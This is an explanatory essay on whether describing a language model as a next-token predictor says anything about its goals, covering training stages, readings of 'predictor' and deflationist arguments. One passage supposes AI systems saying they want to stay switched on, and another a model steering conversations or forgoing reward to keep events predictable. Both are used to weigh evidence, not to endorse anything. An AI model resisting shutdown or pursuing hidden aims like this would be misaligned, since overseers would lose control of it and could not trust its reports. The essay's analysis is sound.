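# Does calling an AI system a statistical predictor say anything about its goals?

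## How language models are trained, and five things "predictor" can mean

A large language model is a neural network (a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values) that takes in text and computes how probable each possible continuation is. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. In everyday argument, people often say that a model is just statistics or only predicts the next word, and they usually conclude that it cannot plan, let alone have goals.

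Boris the Brave, in *Next Token Prediction is a Misleading Term*, complains of often hearing that language models are next-token predictors and *therefore* cannot do some task, do no real thinking, or merely guess. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, lists related slogans, such as "glorified autocomplete" and "stochastic parrots", and points out that several began as narrower claims. "Stochastic parrots" was shorthand for a broad critique of the models' scale, the sources of their data and the harm that synthetic text can do, but people later used it as an account of what the models are. Deflationists conclude that mental terms such as "wants" or "believes" are misplaced when applied to language models. Whether they are right depends a good deal on what they mean by "predicts", which is hard to pin down without knowing how a model is trained.

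### Tokens, log loss and sampling

Before any text reaches the model, a separate program cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. Williamson (2026), in *AI and humanity's long conversation*, gives the example "I've never tickled an echidna!", which is split into ten tokens, including "tick", "led", "ech", "id" and "na". *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report by the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes a family of open models, all but the smallest of which use a list of 250,624 tokens. At every position in a text, each of these larger models outputs 250,624 probabilities that add up to one.

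One could estimate these probabilities by counting. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, did so by hand in 1948 for pairs of words. As Williamson tells it, Shannon opened a random book at a random page, read until he found the current word, wrote down the word after it, and repeated this with the new word. The result begins "THE HEAD AND IN FRONTAL ATTACK ON AN ENGLISH WRITER". The method soon stops working for longer sequences, because most of them have never occurred. When Williamson wrote the notes, a Google search did not find "tickled an echidna" on the internet. So developers take a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, and adjust its internal values (its weights) until it gives sensible probabilities even for sequences missing from the data.

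Training adjusts the weights to reduce a penalty called the log loss. The developers run the network on existing text, and the penalty for each token is minus the natural logarithm of *p*, the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next. If *p* is 0.25, the penalty is ln 4, about 1.39. It is 0.69 at 0.5, 4.61 at 0.01, and zero at 1. An untrained network spreads its probability almost evenly over the list of tokens, so with the K2 list the penalty starts at about 12.4 per token. An algorithm calculates which way to move each weight to make the penalty a little smaller, moves all the weights by a small step, and repeats this with the next batch of text. Williamson reproduces samples from a small transformer during training on Shakespeare. After 200 such steps, its continuation of "To be or not" is gibberish. After 2,400, it looks like a play at a glance.

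The losses on single tokens add up to the negative log of the whole sequence's probability. If three tokens in a row had probabilities of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.8, the product rule would give the sequence a probability of 0.1, and the three losses would sum to ln 10, about 2.30. Lowering the total loss across tokens is therefore equivalent to making whole texts more probable.

Log loss also has a minimum, which explains why people associate it with accuracy. Suppose a certain opening continues with "tea" three times in four and with "coffee" the rest of the time. A model that outputs 0.75 and 0.25 has an average loss of 0.56. An underconfident model that outputs 0.5 and 0.5 has an average loss of 0.69, and an overconfident one that outputs 0.9 and 0.1 has 0.65. The true frequencies give the lowest possible average loss, called the entropy of the source, which is above zero because the text itself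 is partly unpredictable.

To generate text, a program draws one token at random according to the model's probabilities, appends it to the text, runs the model again on the longer text, and repeats. The program can also adjust the probabilities before drawing. With a "temperature" of 0.5, for instance, it squares them and rescales the results, which turns 0.75 and 0.25 into 0.9 and 0.1. The word "tea" then appears more often in the output than it did in the source, although the model is unchanged. Lin therefore distinguishes the distribution a model has learned from the samples people see.

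### The later stages of training

Everything described so far is part of pre-training, which produces a base model, a language model trained only to predict text. Williamson describes a base model as a slightly lossy compression of the internet, one that produces insults, lies and gibberish about as often as they appear in the relevant part of the internet. The products that people talk to have had further training.

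The largest K2-Horizon model was pre-trained on 15.1 trillion tokens and then mid-trained on about 1.9 trillion. Mid-training keeps the same objective but uses more carefully selected text, such as long documents, code and records of AI agents at work. According to *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026), frontier models now generally have this middle stage. Post-training comes next and combines two rather different things.

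One is fine-tuning on demonstrations, which are examples of the responses the developers want. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes this as raising the probability of the demonstrated responses until the model's own outputs start to look like them. The penalty is still log loss, and the model still has a given text to match.

The other is reinforcement learning, which makes outputs more likely when they earn a reward. In the K2 case, the model acts in an environment such as a search engine or a simulated user, a verifier scores the outcome, and the update makes successful actions more likely. There is no text for the output to match. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) lists the objectives for a run of OLMo 2, a small open model. Mid-training and fine-tuning use log loss. Preference tuning then pushes the model towards whichever of two responses a judge prefers. In the final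 two stages, the reward is ten times the verifier's score.

Suppose the model makes four attempts at a sum and gets one right, so that the rewards are 10, 0, 0 and 0. The usual method subtracts the group's average, 2.5, and divides by the group's standard deviation, which leaves about +1.7 for the right attempt and −0.6 for each wrong one. Training then raises the probability of the tokens in the right attempt and lowers it for the others. The right attempt need not resemble anything a person has written, but the model has to produce it, since reinforcement learning, as *What Broke & Why* notes, "cannot reinforce an attempt the model never makes". Pre-training therefore still shapes the result, because it affects which attempts the model makes.

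The order of the stages varies. The K2 Team applied reinforcement learning to five separate copies of their largest model, each for a different domain, such as search or scientific reasoning. They then merged the copies and finished with a round of fine-tuning, so the last stage of training was text prediction again. Commercial developers give much less detail. Anthropic (2026) states that Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, was pretrained on large datasets and then had "substantial post-training", but does not give the proportions.

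Finally, people use the model, increasingly as an agent. A surrounding program reads part of the model's output as a command (search for this, run that code), carries it out, and adds the result to the model's next input. Each call to the model still yields probabilities for a token. But the loop as a whole can work as a policy, a rule for choosing actions based on what has happened so far, and Lin argues that claims about capability and risk should therefore specify the whole system. In one of Lin's examples, a model with access to genetics databases scored 0.83 on a genomics test, while models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44.

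### Goals, planning, agency and Marr's levels

This report uses "goal" and "plan" more narrowly than ordinary speech does. A system is goal-directed if one can predict its behaviour well by supposing that it selects actions for their effect on some outcome, and that outcome is its goal. This definition doesn't require consciousness or feeling. Planning means representing a later step and using that representation to shape an earlier one, as when a person packs an umbrella at breakfast for the walk home. An agent acts towards a goal in surroundings that respond to its actions, observes the result and adjusts.

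Philosophers define that last notion more or less strictly, and Millière and Buckner (2026) report two versions in *The Philosophy of Language Models*. Patrick Butlin counts a system as an agent only if it can learn which of its outputs are useful as means to an end, including an end that takes several steps to reach. Leonard Dung treats agency as a matter of degree along several dimensions. On his account, language models are low on autonomy but count as goal-directed, and he lists accurate text prediction among their objectives. Calling prediction one of their objectives is a much bigger claim than it looks, for reasons given below under the aim reading.

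The neuroscientist David Marr, who worked on vision, argued that an information-processing system needs description at three levels: the problem it solves, the procedure it uses, and the physical parts that carry out the procedure. A shop till, for example, solves the problem of adding up prices. Its procedure might be column-by-column addition with carrying, in decimal or in binary, and its parts might be cogs or transistors. A description at one level doesn't fully determine the others, since a till with cogs and a till with transistors can follow the same procedure, and two tills with identical chips can follow different ones.

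"It predicts the next word" sounds like a statement about the problem, so it takes a further argument to conclude "It cannot plan", which is a statement about the procedure. Millière and Buckner warn against the "redescription fallacy" of inferring that because pre-training minimises prediction error, a model only predicts tokens and therefore cannot reason.

### Five readings of "it is a predictor"

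Someone who calls a language model a predictor may mean any of the following.

- Output reading: the system outputs a probability for each possible next token.
- Training reading: developers adjusted its weights to give high probability to the text they trained it on.
- Accuracy reading: its outputs match the true conditional probabilities of some data source, in other words how often each token really follows a given context there.
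- Mechanism reading: inside there is only a record of which words go with which, with no model of the world and no search.
- Aim reading: the system acts so as to make its own predictions come true.

In Marr's terms, the output and accuracy readings concern the problem being solved, and the mechanism reading concerns the procedure. The training reading fits none of his levels because it concerns the system's history. The aim reading also concerns a problem, but a different one, since calculating the chance of rain is not the same as making it rain to fulfil a forecast.

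Three simple systems pull the readings apart.

The first is a lookup table of sentences. A program stores every sentence in a library. Given an opening, it finds the stored sentences that begin that way and reports what fraction of them continue with each word. (It resembles a machine that the philosopher Ned Block imagined in 1981, which converses by looking up the user's words in a giant database of all possible exchanges.) The mechanism reading is fully true of this program. So is the training reading, if table entries count as weights, because the fractions are exactly the numbers that minimise log loss on those sentences. Whether the accuracy reading is true depends on which text the program is meant to predict. The table is perfect for the library but useless for English at large, because it has no entry for a sentence the library lacks, such as the one about the tickled echidna.

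Another example is a chess program trained only to predict experts' moves. Its developers train a network on records of expert games to lower its loss on the moves the experts played, and they don't reward it for winning. If the program always plays the move it rates most probable, it will still beat many amateurs, and an onlooker who assumes it is aiming for checkmate will predict its moves fairly well. Those predictions will fail in positions where experts usually go wrong, because the program will reproduce the usual mistake, which a program that selected moves for their effect on the result would avoid.

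How such a program was trained does not settle what is inside it. The closest real case in Millière and Buckner's survey is Othello-GPT, a transformer that researchers trained only on transcripts of moves in the board game Othello. Other researchers could read the state of the board from the network's internal activity, and when they altered that activity to "flip" a square, the network predicted moves that would be legal on the altered board. So training only for prediction produced at least a minimal model of a very small world. Later work complicated this finding by suggesting that the network relies on many local rules, some of which conflict. Millière and Buckner also see no evidence that the network plays out sequences of future moves, although they cite other work that found look-ahead in a transformer trained on chess.

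The last system is a traditional weather model. Physicists wrote equations for air, heat and moisture. Forecasters feed in today's measurements and compute forward in small steps. They do this fifty times with slightly different starting values, and if it rains in thirty of the runs, the forecast chance of rain is 60%. With "tomorrow's weather" in place of "the next token", the output reading is true. The training reading is false, apart from some tuning. The accuracy reading is roughly true if it rains on about 60% of the days with a 60% forecast. The mechanism reading is clearly false, because the whole program is a model of the world.

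| Reading | Lookup table | Chess imitator | Weather model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | True | True, for moves | True, for weather |
| Training | True, with entries for weights | True | False |
| Accuracy | True of the library, false of English | A matter of degree | Roughly true |
| Mechanism | True | Open | False |
| Aim | False | False | False |

The weather model has a rich model of the world, yet it has no goals and does not plan. It represents later states, but no later state influences an earlier step. So refuting the mechanism reading is not enough to show that a system wants anything.

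Every entry in the bottom row is false, so we need an invented case to show what the aim reading would involve. Suppose the weather model had a fleet of cloud-seeding aircraft and sent them up whenever it had forecast rain. Its accuracy would probably improve. We therefore can't tell from a good forecasting record alone whether a system only predicts events or also brings them about. We have to look at what the system does, and whether it would still do it if the forecast were different.

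### What would make each reading true of a current model

The output reading is true by construction of nearly every current model, and it remains true after reinforcement learning. (The exceptions are diffusion models, which, as Boris the Brave notes, do not output their tokens in sequence.) But reinforcement learning changes what the probabilities mean. In a base model, a probability of 0.75 for "tea" estimates how often "tea" comes next in the data. After reinforcement learning, it is the rate at which the system will produce "tea", before any sampling settings are applied. Boris the Brave concludes that by this point the model is not trying to "predict" any specific token in a meaningful sense. That seems right about what the probabilities mean, but it doesn't contradict someone who uses "predictor" only in the output sense.

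The training reading is true in that these models were trained to predict text, but they were not trained only to do that, because their developers went on to use reinforcement learning. The weaker claim that they are *mostly* trained to predict text seems fair for the largest K2 model, which was trained to predict 17 trillion tokens before post-training began. A commenter on Boris the Brave's post defends the phrase on roughly these grounds. The commenter suggests that people who use it know about reinforcement learning, and mean that many of the models' shortcomings, such as skills that are strong only where data is plentiful, come from the large share of prediction in their development. This is a sensible claim about shortcomings, but it is less clear how it would apply to goals, because the share of tokens does not measure how much each stage changed the model's behaviour.

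For the accuracy reading one has to name the source. For a base model, the source is the training mix, which is no longer the same thing as human writing: the K2 Team generated roughly 10 trillion tokens of synthetic text for pre-training. Relative to its mix, a base model can in principle do very well. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) proves that minimising next-token log loss leads to models that an observer with limited computing power cannot tell apart, statistically, from the data. The proof concerns the minimising of log loss, and a reward pulls elsewhere. If people on the internet get a certain sum right 40% of the time, a model that gets it right 99% of the time earns more reward and matches the internet worse. The OLMo 2 run does include a penalty for drifting away from a reference model, but with a coefficient of just 0.01. To establish the accuracy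 reading for a model after reinforcement learning, someone would have to pick a source, measure the model's log loss on fresh text from it, and find the loss close to the entropy. (Nobody knows the entropy of English exactly, so in practice the comparison would be with the base model.)

The mechanism reading would be true if researchers looked inside language models and found only associations between words. They have already found evidence against its strongest form. Millière and Buckner describe experiments in which researchers erased information about whether a subject was singular or plural from a model's internal activity. This made the model worse at choosing the right verb form, so models do use abstract features of a sentence. These experiments only concern grammar, however, and Millière and Buckner say it is more controversial whether language models use the structure of real things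 in the way Othello-GPT uses the structure of its board. There is also evidence that language models plan. Reinforcement learning does not settle the matter either way, since a reward can strengthen a shallow habit as easily as a search.

The remaining reading is the aim reading, on which the model pursues accurate prediction as a goal. A model that generates text trivially fulfils its own predictions, since the program tends to pick tokens to which the model gives a high probability. For the reading to be true in a sense that matters, the model would have to select actions *because* they make events more predictable to it. For example, it might steer a conversation towards clichés, or pass up some reward to stay in an environment it can forecast. Pre-training gives a model no practice at this, because the text already exists and the model's predictions don't affect which token comes next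 in the data. During reinforcement learning the model's outputs do affect what follows, but it is scored on success at the task, not on how well it predicted the result. So no stage rewards this behaviour directly, though training could still produce it, since training can instil things that nobody rewarded. To support Dung's item, that models pursue accurate text prediction as an objective, we would need evidence that they steer events in this way, which a low log loss does not provide.

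### What a description rules out

The empirical content of a claim is the set of observations that would count against it. "It will rain tomorrow" has empirical content because a dry day would refute it, while "It will rain tomorrow or it will not" has none because no observation could. Cognitive scientists have long argued over whether the theory that the brain performs Bayesian inference has empirical content, since critics say it can fit any behaviour.

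The output reading excludes diffusion models, but it doesn't exclude any way of choosing words. Each next token has some probability given the tokens so far, whatever process composes the text and whatever the text is for. A blackmailer who writes a letter one word at a time therefore satisfies the output reading too.

So the thing to check is whether a description has content about goals in particular, and the check is a comparison. A description D bears on whether a system has goals only if D is more probable on one answer than on the other. Write G for "the system is goal-directed". Bayes' rule, in the form that uses odds, is then:

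$$\frac{P(G \mid D)}{P(\text{not } G \mid D)} = \frac{P(D \mid G)}{P(D \mid \text{not } G)} \times \frac{P(G)}{P(\text{not } G)}$$

The last fraction comes from the prior, the probabilities that a reasoner gives to the two hypotheses before seeing the evidence. The middle fraction is the likelihood ratio, which determines how much the evidence changes the odds. Suppose there are 200 systems, of which 100 are goal-directed and 100 are not, so that the prior is even. If D is true of all 200, the ratio is 1, and learning that a system fits D leaves the probability that it is goal-directed at 50%. If D is true of 60 of the goal-directed systems and 20 of the others, the ratio is 3. Of the 80 systems that fit D, 60 are goal-directed, so the probability rises to 75%. If the numbers were reversed, it would fall to 25%. The result also depends on the prior. With a prior of 10%, a ratio of 3 raises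 the probability only to 25%.

The 60 and the 20 are invented, and people will disagree about the figures for real systems. The ratio also depends on what the listener already knows. Anyone who has heard that a system is an ordinary language model can assume the output reading, so hearing it again gives them no new evidence about the system's goals. Learning that a model was trained *only* on text prediction may well give them some, and how much is an empirical question about what text prediction tends to produce.

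If the mechanism reading is true, the system cannot plan, because planning needs a representation of a later step and on this reading the system has none. It can still be goal-directed. Chess programmers have built tables that cover every position with seven or fewer pieces, and a program that reads its moves from such a table plays those endings perfectly. You can predict the program's behaviour very well by supposing that it selects moves in order to win. It does no searching while it plays, because the programmers did the searching when they built the table.

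On the aim reading, a predictor is a system that acts to make its own predictions come true. Such a system selects actions for their effect on an outcome, which no system without goals could do. Anyone who means this by "it is only a predictor" is therefore saying that the system has a goal, although the word "only" suggests the opposite.

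## The argument from "it only predicts" to "it has no goals"

People rarely spell out how they get from "it only predicts the next word" to "it has no goals". Written out as premises, the reasoning is roughly this:

1. The system is a predictor.
2. Prediction fully explains what the system does.
3. If we can fully explain what a system does without mentioning goals, we have no reason to posit goals.
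4. So we have no reason to posit goals in this system.

The argument does show that we have no reason to think the system has goals, but this is weaker than showing that it has none. Silence from an attic is evidence that there is no cat in it only because a cat would probably make some noise. Similarly, a lack of evidence for goals counts against them only if goals would probably have produced behaviour that prediction could not explain. If "prediction" can explain any behaviour, no such behaviour is possible, so its absence is not evidence against goals.

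The argument also works only if "predictor" keeps one meaning throughout. On the output reading, premise 1 is true, but premise 2 then means only that each word had some probability, which explains a blackmailer's letter equally well. On the mechanism reading, premise 2 seems much more plausible, since a bare record of which words go together might well account for a system's output. But premise 1 is then a disputed claim about what is inside the model.

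### Text without intent

The best-known version of the argument concerns meaning more than goals. In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) were writing about GPT-3 and other models of that time. They start from human conversation, in which a speaker intends to get something across and a listener works out what it is by modelling what the speaker knows and believes. They argue that text from a language model is not "grounded in communicative intent", or in any model of the world or of the reader, because the training data "never included sharing thoughts with a listener" and the machine can't do so. On their account, the model stitches together word sequences from its training data according to how such sequences combine, and readers supply the meaning. They add that steering a model towards certain topics or styles doesn't give it communicative intent.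 To distinguish steering from communicative intent, they suggest asking whether the system, or the organisation that deploys it, is accountable for the truth of its output.

Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, applies the same view to current chatbots by comparing them with ELIZA, a program Joseph Weizenbaum published in 1966. ELIZA imitated a psychotherapist by turning the user's statements into questions ("You hate me" became "What makes you think I hate you?"). Weizenbaum expected that anyone who saw the rules would realise the program understood nothing, but his secretary asked him to leave the room so she could use it in private. Today's models are far more complex, but Bender maintains that at a fundamental level they too are "only manipulating linguistic form". Bender argues that people have to imagine a mind behind any text to make sense of it, and that with a chatbot they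 still do this out of habit, "imagining a mind that isn't there". On claims that models reason, Bender similarly argues that the system models the distribution of words and the people testing it read reasoning into the result.

*We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'* (Bender and Inie, 2026) comes closest to a claim about goals. Bender and Inie object to saying that someone "asked" a chatbot something or that it "lied", because these verbs imply an intent and a desire to communicate. They also object to sentences such as "ChatGPT helps the students", which treat the system as "an agent in its own right" and hide the people who build and use it. They prefer to say what a system is good *for* rather than what it is good *at*. They also revive computer scientist Drew McDermott's 1976 advice that a researcher who has named a program's main loop UNDERSTAND should rename it G0034 and see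 whether anyone can still be convinced that it understands.

There are two claims here, and the evidence for the first is much stronger. The first is that people will see a mind in fluent text whether or not there is one. ELIZA is good evidence for that, so the feeling of talking to someone should hardly change anybody's estimate of whether a mind is there, because the feeling is about as likely either way. But this only removes a bad reason for positing a mind. The second claim, that no mind is there, rests on the phrase "only manipulating linguistic form". This is the mechanism reading again, and the Othello experiments already count against its strongest form. Bender has also put the point more softly. In the slides for a 2024 talk, *Meaning making with artificial interlocutors and risks of language technology*, she writes that artificial agents have "at best limited capacity for communicative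 intent" and that only some language systems have none.

A system could have no communicative intent and still have goals. A chess program that picks its moves in order to win has a goal, in the sense defined earlier, though it isn't trying to communicate anything.

McDermott's advice is fair because following it could either support or weaken the claim that a system has a goal. A researcher can rename the supposed goal G0034, block the system's usual route to it, and see whether the system finds another.

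On a more moderate view than the flat denial, it is harmless to say that a chatbot "wants" to help, just as people say that a printer wants more magenta, as long as everyone knows it is shorthand. Believing something, in the full sense, requires some ability to check it against the world and revise it. A bare model has no such ability, but a larger system that can run searches or use a camera has some. The matching requirement for goals would be that the system can find out that it has failed and try something else. An agent that runs its code, reads the error message and edits the code can do this, but a base model continuing a paragraph can't. So under this view, unlike the flat denial, the answer depends on the system.

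### Four ways to explain a mind away

Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, examine arguments that use a model's causal history to undercut the evidence that it has mental states. They sort these arguments by the facts they appeal to (how developers trained the model, or how it computes its outputs) and by what the facts are supposed to show. A superfluity argument is meant to show that we don't need the mental state to explain the behaviour. An exclusion argument is meant to show that the system is of the wrong kind, so that the mental state isn't even a candidate explanation. Their four examples are roughly these:

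| | Superfluity | Exclusion |
|---|---|---|
| From training | Models report experiences because their training text is full of such reports, so experiences add nothing to the explanation. | Coherent text is a sign of understanding only in something that learned language by working out what speakers meant. |
| From mechanism | A model's apparent assertions are successful next-token predictions, so beliefs add nothing. | Pain needs a body, and matrix multiplication is a disembodied process. |

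The numbered argument above is a superfluity argument. Grzankowski and colleagues argue that such an argument works only if the debunking explanation competes with the mental one, so that accepting one means rejecting the other, and is also the better explanation.

Explanations at different levels often don't compete. An engineer could explain a satnav's detour completely in terms of voltages, and it would still be true that the satnav was avoiding a closed bridge. Likewise, a neuroscientist might explain why someone reached for a glass without mentioning thirst. The debunker therefore has to accept that the same reasoning shows that people have no wants, or explain why it applies only to models. Some philosophers do think that neural causes leave no causal role for wants. Anyone who agrees can keep premise 3, but the argument then no longer distinguishes language models from people.

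Explanations from training face a similar problem. Predicting the next token of "2 + 2 =" is an arithmetic task, and predicting the end of a syllogism is a logical one. So saying that a model learned to predict text doesn't rule out that it learned to reason, because it may have learned to reason in order to predict text. This reply works better for abilities than for goals, though. A model may have to do some logic to predict a proof, but to predict a schemer's next line in a novel, it only has to represent what the schemer wants, without wanting it too.

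### Which explanation is better?

Debunkers usually appeal to parsimony, because their explanation does without the extra mental entities. But parsimony decides between two explanations only when they are otherwise equally good, and Grzankowski and colleagues think these are not. In the Sally-Anne task, Sally hides a marble, Anne moves it while Sally is away, and the person or model has to say where Sally will look. If a model passes because it can track what others believe, it should pass other tests of that ability. "It predicts the next token" is compatible with either result on those tests. Grzankowski and colleagues compare this to explaining human behaviour by facts about matter in motion. Such explanations are possible in principle, but they "retrospectively explain everything while predicting nothing".

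A debunker could answer that the explanation does predict something, that success will be brittle and will vanish when someone changes the details. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that this prediction comes from a different hypothesis, that the model matches superficial patterns. They are right about the bare claim that a model only predicts, but a more detailed explanation of its training can support this prediction. Their paper describes an old riddle in which a father dies in a crash and the surgeon says of the injured son, "that boy is my son!" The expected answer is that the surgeon is the mother. Models still gave this answer when the riddle was changed so that the *mother* had died. Anyone who knew how often the original riddle appears in print could have guessed that models might make this mistake.

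Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether attributing a belief to a model helps predict its other answers. They used 500 cases in each of three settings: whether to test a patient for kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf is secretly the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment will produce the higher result. They gave the model 16 different prompts for each case, some asking for a probability and others for a decision, such as whether to take a bet at stated odds. They inferred a single number for each case, the model's degree of belief, from its answers to some of the prompts, and used that number to predict its answers to the rest.

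A test like this could easily have been uninformative because, as Smolin and Wilder point out, a single number can in principle encode any behaviour if the rule that turns it into answers is flexible enough. So they used simple rules under which, for instance, a stronger belief always pushes a yes-or-no decision in the same direction. For highly capable models, the predictions put cases in the right order about 80 to 95% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Weaker models did much worse. For the most capable models, the method also worked on settings and ways of framing the decision that they had not used to fit it.

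All of these models output probabilities for the next token, so that description can't explain why the belief hypothesis fits some of them so much better than others. This counts against premise 2 on the output reading. It is weaker evidence about goals, because the prompts often told the model which payoffs to use. A comparable test for goals would be to infer a system's goals from some of its choices and then use them to predict its choices in new situations.

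### What models say about themselves

Debunking does work in one important case, that of models' reports of their own experiences. Grzankowski and colleagues grant that training on people's reports of their experiences plausibly fully explains why models produce such reports, and that this explanation competes with the idea that the models really have experiences. The same reasoning applies to wants. People often write that they want to be free or don't want to die, so a model trained on their writing may produce these sentences whether or not it wants anything.

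Suppose that 100 AI systems want to stay switched on and 100 do not. Because they all learned from human text, 90 of the systems that want to stay on say so when asked, but 80 of the others also say they want to. Of the 170 that make this statement, 90 want to stay on, so hearing it raises the probability that a system wants to stay on from 50% to only 53%. The figures are invented, but the likelihood ratio (here 90% to 80%, or about 1.1) will be close to 1 whenever training makes the statement likely in both cases. Denials are similarly weak evidence. If developers fine-tune a model on demonstrations in which an assistant says it has no desires, the model will tend to say the same whether or not it has any.

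Some self-reports can still be evidence. Smolin and Wilder found that when capable models state a probability, it is a relatively good measure of the belief that predicts their other answers. They could establish this because they could compare the stated probabilities with those other answers. A statement about wants might likewise deserve some weight if it predicted what the system does when getting what it says it wants is difficult or means giving something up.

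Human writing describes people pursuing what they want as well as talking about it, so a model could imitate both. A debunker might argue that the model's pursuit of a goal is therefore only imitation too. But calling an agent "goal-directed" means only that assuming it has a goal is a good way to predict what it does, and this is true of an agent that imitates pursuit well enough to notice obstacles and find ways round them.

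### Systems of the wrong kind

An exclusion argument is meant to rule out a mental explanation of behaviour in advance, so it doesn't need to offer a better one. *Stochastic Parrots* makes this kind of argument when it says that models' fluency can't be a sign of understanding because they never shared thoughts with a listener. Grzankowski and colleagues object that it is hard to show either that models lack a given feature or that the feature is necessary for having mental states. Models may well learn to represent people's intentions while learning to predict text, or during reinforcement learning in which the reward comes from an estimate of what people prefer. Models do lack bodies, but cognitive scientists disagree about whether experience requires one.

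The first objection shows only that models *may* represent intentions, and it would take experiments to show that they do. Still, it seems right to place the burden of proof on anyone who claims that a particular history rules out a mental state.

A chess engine will take an undefended queen even though nothing can go badly for the engine, and an opponent who doesn't expect this will lose. Perhaps only living things can want anything in some rich sense, since only for them can matters go well or badly. But that wouldn't rule out goals in the sense we use to predict what a system will do.

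Grzankowski and colleagues end with a position they call modest inflationism. They count people's readiness to describe models in mental terms as some evidence for doing so, though science can overturn that evidence, as it does for someone taken in by the chatbot ELIZA. They would allow descriptions in terms of beliefs and desires, because these have plausible definitions that are undemanding, but they are much more cautious about consciousness. The philosopher Jerry Fodor, for example, defines a desire as an internal state that represents something and plays the usual causal role of a desire. Grzankowski and colleagues claim that a system with such states would have something real and mental, even if it is leaner than a human desire, though they don't insist that Fodor is right about people.

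The appeal to what people ordinarily say is the weakest part of this argument, because people readily say the same of ELIZA. The appeal to definitions is more useful. Fodor's definition is stricter than the earlier definition of goal-directedness. The chess table for seven-piece endings meets the earlier one, since it is easy to predict as a system trying to win, but it fails Fodor's because it contains no state that represents winning and drives the moves. Researchers can investigate whether a language model contains such states by looking inside it.

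### Are people predictors too?

Scott Alexander gives a different reply in Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*. The journalist Kelsey Piper had pointed out that models also go through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and commenters had answered that these are just extra layers on a machine that basically predicts tokens. Alexander thinks this confuses levels of optimisation. Evolution shaped the human genome for survival and reproduction. The genome builds a brain that, on Alexander's account, learns by predicting its next sensation, and this learning produces a model of the world that runs on neurons. With AI, companies take the place of evolution, and next-token prediction takes the place of predicting sensations. Alexander concludes that AI models are predictors on exactly the levels where people are.

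Alexander compares training to evolution. Evolution selected people for reproducing, but someone doing a sum isn't thinking about sex, and a monk may use a brain that evolved for reproduction to take a vow of celibacy. So the standard that shaped a system need not appear in what the system does. Alexander also cites Anthropic research on how Claude predicts where a line of text will break. The researchers found that Claude tracks how many characters the line has so far and compares this with the expected length. Although this task is literally next-token prediction, Claude's internal computation looked more like measuring than like recalling which token tends to follow which.

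Alexander admits that the comparison is slightly off, because it pairs the outermost human level (evolution) with an inner level of AI (token prediction). This hardly weakens the case against the inference, since one clear example of a process that selects for one thing and produces a creature that pursues another is enough to show that the inference is unsafe.

The difference between evolution and pre-training matters more if someone uses the comparison as evidence that models do have goals. Evolution also produced organisms without goals, such as moss. It produced animals that want things because wanting food, for example, led them to act in ways that got them food. Pre-training has no counterpart to this, but reinforcement learning does, because the reward depends on what the model's actions bring about. The comparison therefore suits the later stages of training better than pre-training,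 where Alexander applies it.

The other part is the premise that brains learn by prediction. Alexander supports it by citing Wikipedia's description of predictive coding as a theory of how the brain works, and calls the likeness to next-token prediction very close but not exact. Cognitive scientists dispute the related theory that brains are Bayesian. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, made a cruder version of the same comparison in 2022, when he tweeted "I am a stochastic parrot and so r u". Bender treats this as an attempt to deflect criticism, and notes that earlier writers compared the nervous system to hydraulic machinery, a piano and telecommunications wiring. That history is a reason to be wary of the latest comparison, but it doesn't show that it is wrong.

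If the premise is false, Alexander can no longer say that people are predictors on the same levels. Deflationists could then point to a real difference between people and models, but they would still have to explain why it matters for goals. The comparison with evolution would be unaffected, because it doesn't depend on how brains learn. The point that neurons and wants can both explain the same action would also be unaffected, because it requires only that brains have a physical description.

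If the premise is true, it helps less than one might expect. In Alexander's example, a person who meets a tiger predicts the pounce, the roar and the pain of the bite. But an accurate prediction doesn't explain why the person runs away. The person must also mind being bitten, and that aversion may come from evolution rather than from anything learned by predicting.

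## Whether the theory of the Bayesian brain rules anything out

Critics of the theory that brains are Bayesian complain that it fits anything a person might do. Calling a language model a predictor in the output sense has the same problem. Psychologists have argued about this criticism since the early 2010s. They have also run experiments that could have contradicted particular Bayesian accounts, and some of those accounts failed, so the dispute shows fairly well what a description like this needs in order to rule something out.

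### Bayes' rule and the brain

Bayes' rule gives the probability of a hypothesis *H* in the light of some evidence *E*:

$$P(H \mid E) = \frac{P(H) \times P(E \mid H)}{P(E)}$$

Here *P(H)* is the prior, and the likelihood, *P(E | H)*, is how probable the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true. *P(E)* is how probable the evidence is overall, and the result on the left is called the posterior. (Dividing this equation by the same equation for "not *H*" gives the odds version used earlier.)

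*Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience* (Bowers and Davis, 2012) illustrates the rule with an imaginary blood test for lung cancer, which catches 99.5% of cancers and wrongly flags 1% of people without cancer. Suppose 200,000 thirty-year-old men take the test, and 1,000 of them have cancer. The test flags 995 of the men with cancer and 1,990 of those without it, so a man with a positive result has only a 33% chance of having cancer. For a ninety-year-old lifelong smoker with a prior probability of one in three, the same result means a 98% chance of having cancer.

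On the Bayesian theory, perception works in much the same way. Someone across the campus looks like your friend John. It probably is John if he works there, but it isn't if he died twenty years ago, however close the resemblance. Everyone agrees that what people already know affects what they see. The theory adds that the brain combines prior knowledge and evidence in roughly the proportions that Bayes' rule prescribes. To get from beliefs to actions, modellers add a utility function, which gives a value to each possible outcome, and assume that people choose the action with the highest expected value.

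Bayesians often call the result "optimal", by which they mean only that the brain makes nearly the best possible use of the signals it gets, however poor those are. The light-sensitive cells in the human eye, for example, sit behind other layers of cells that distort the image. The theory is compatible with any amount of bad design of this kind.

### Adjusting the parts

Bowers and Davis argue that most Bayesian models of the brain have little empirical content, because a modeller can choose the prior, the likelihood and the utility function after seeing the results. They go through a long list of cases.

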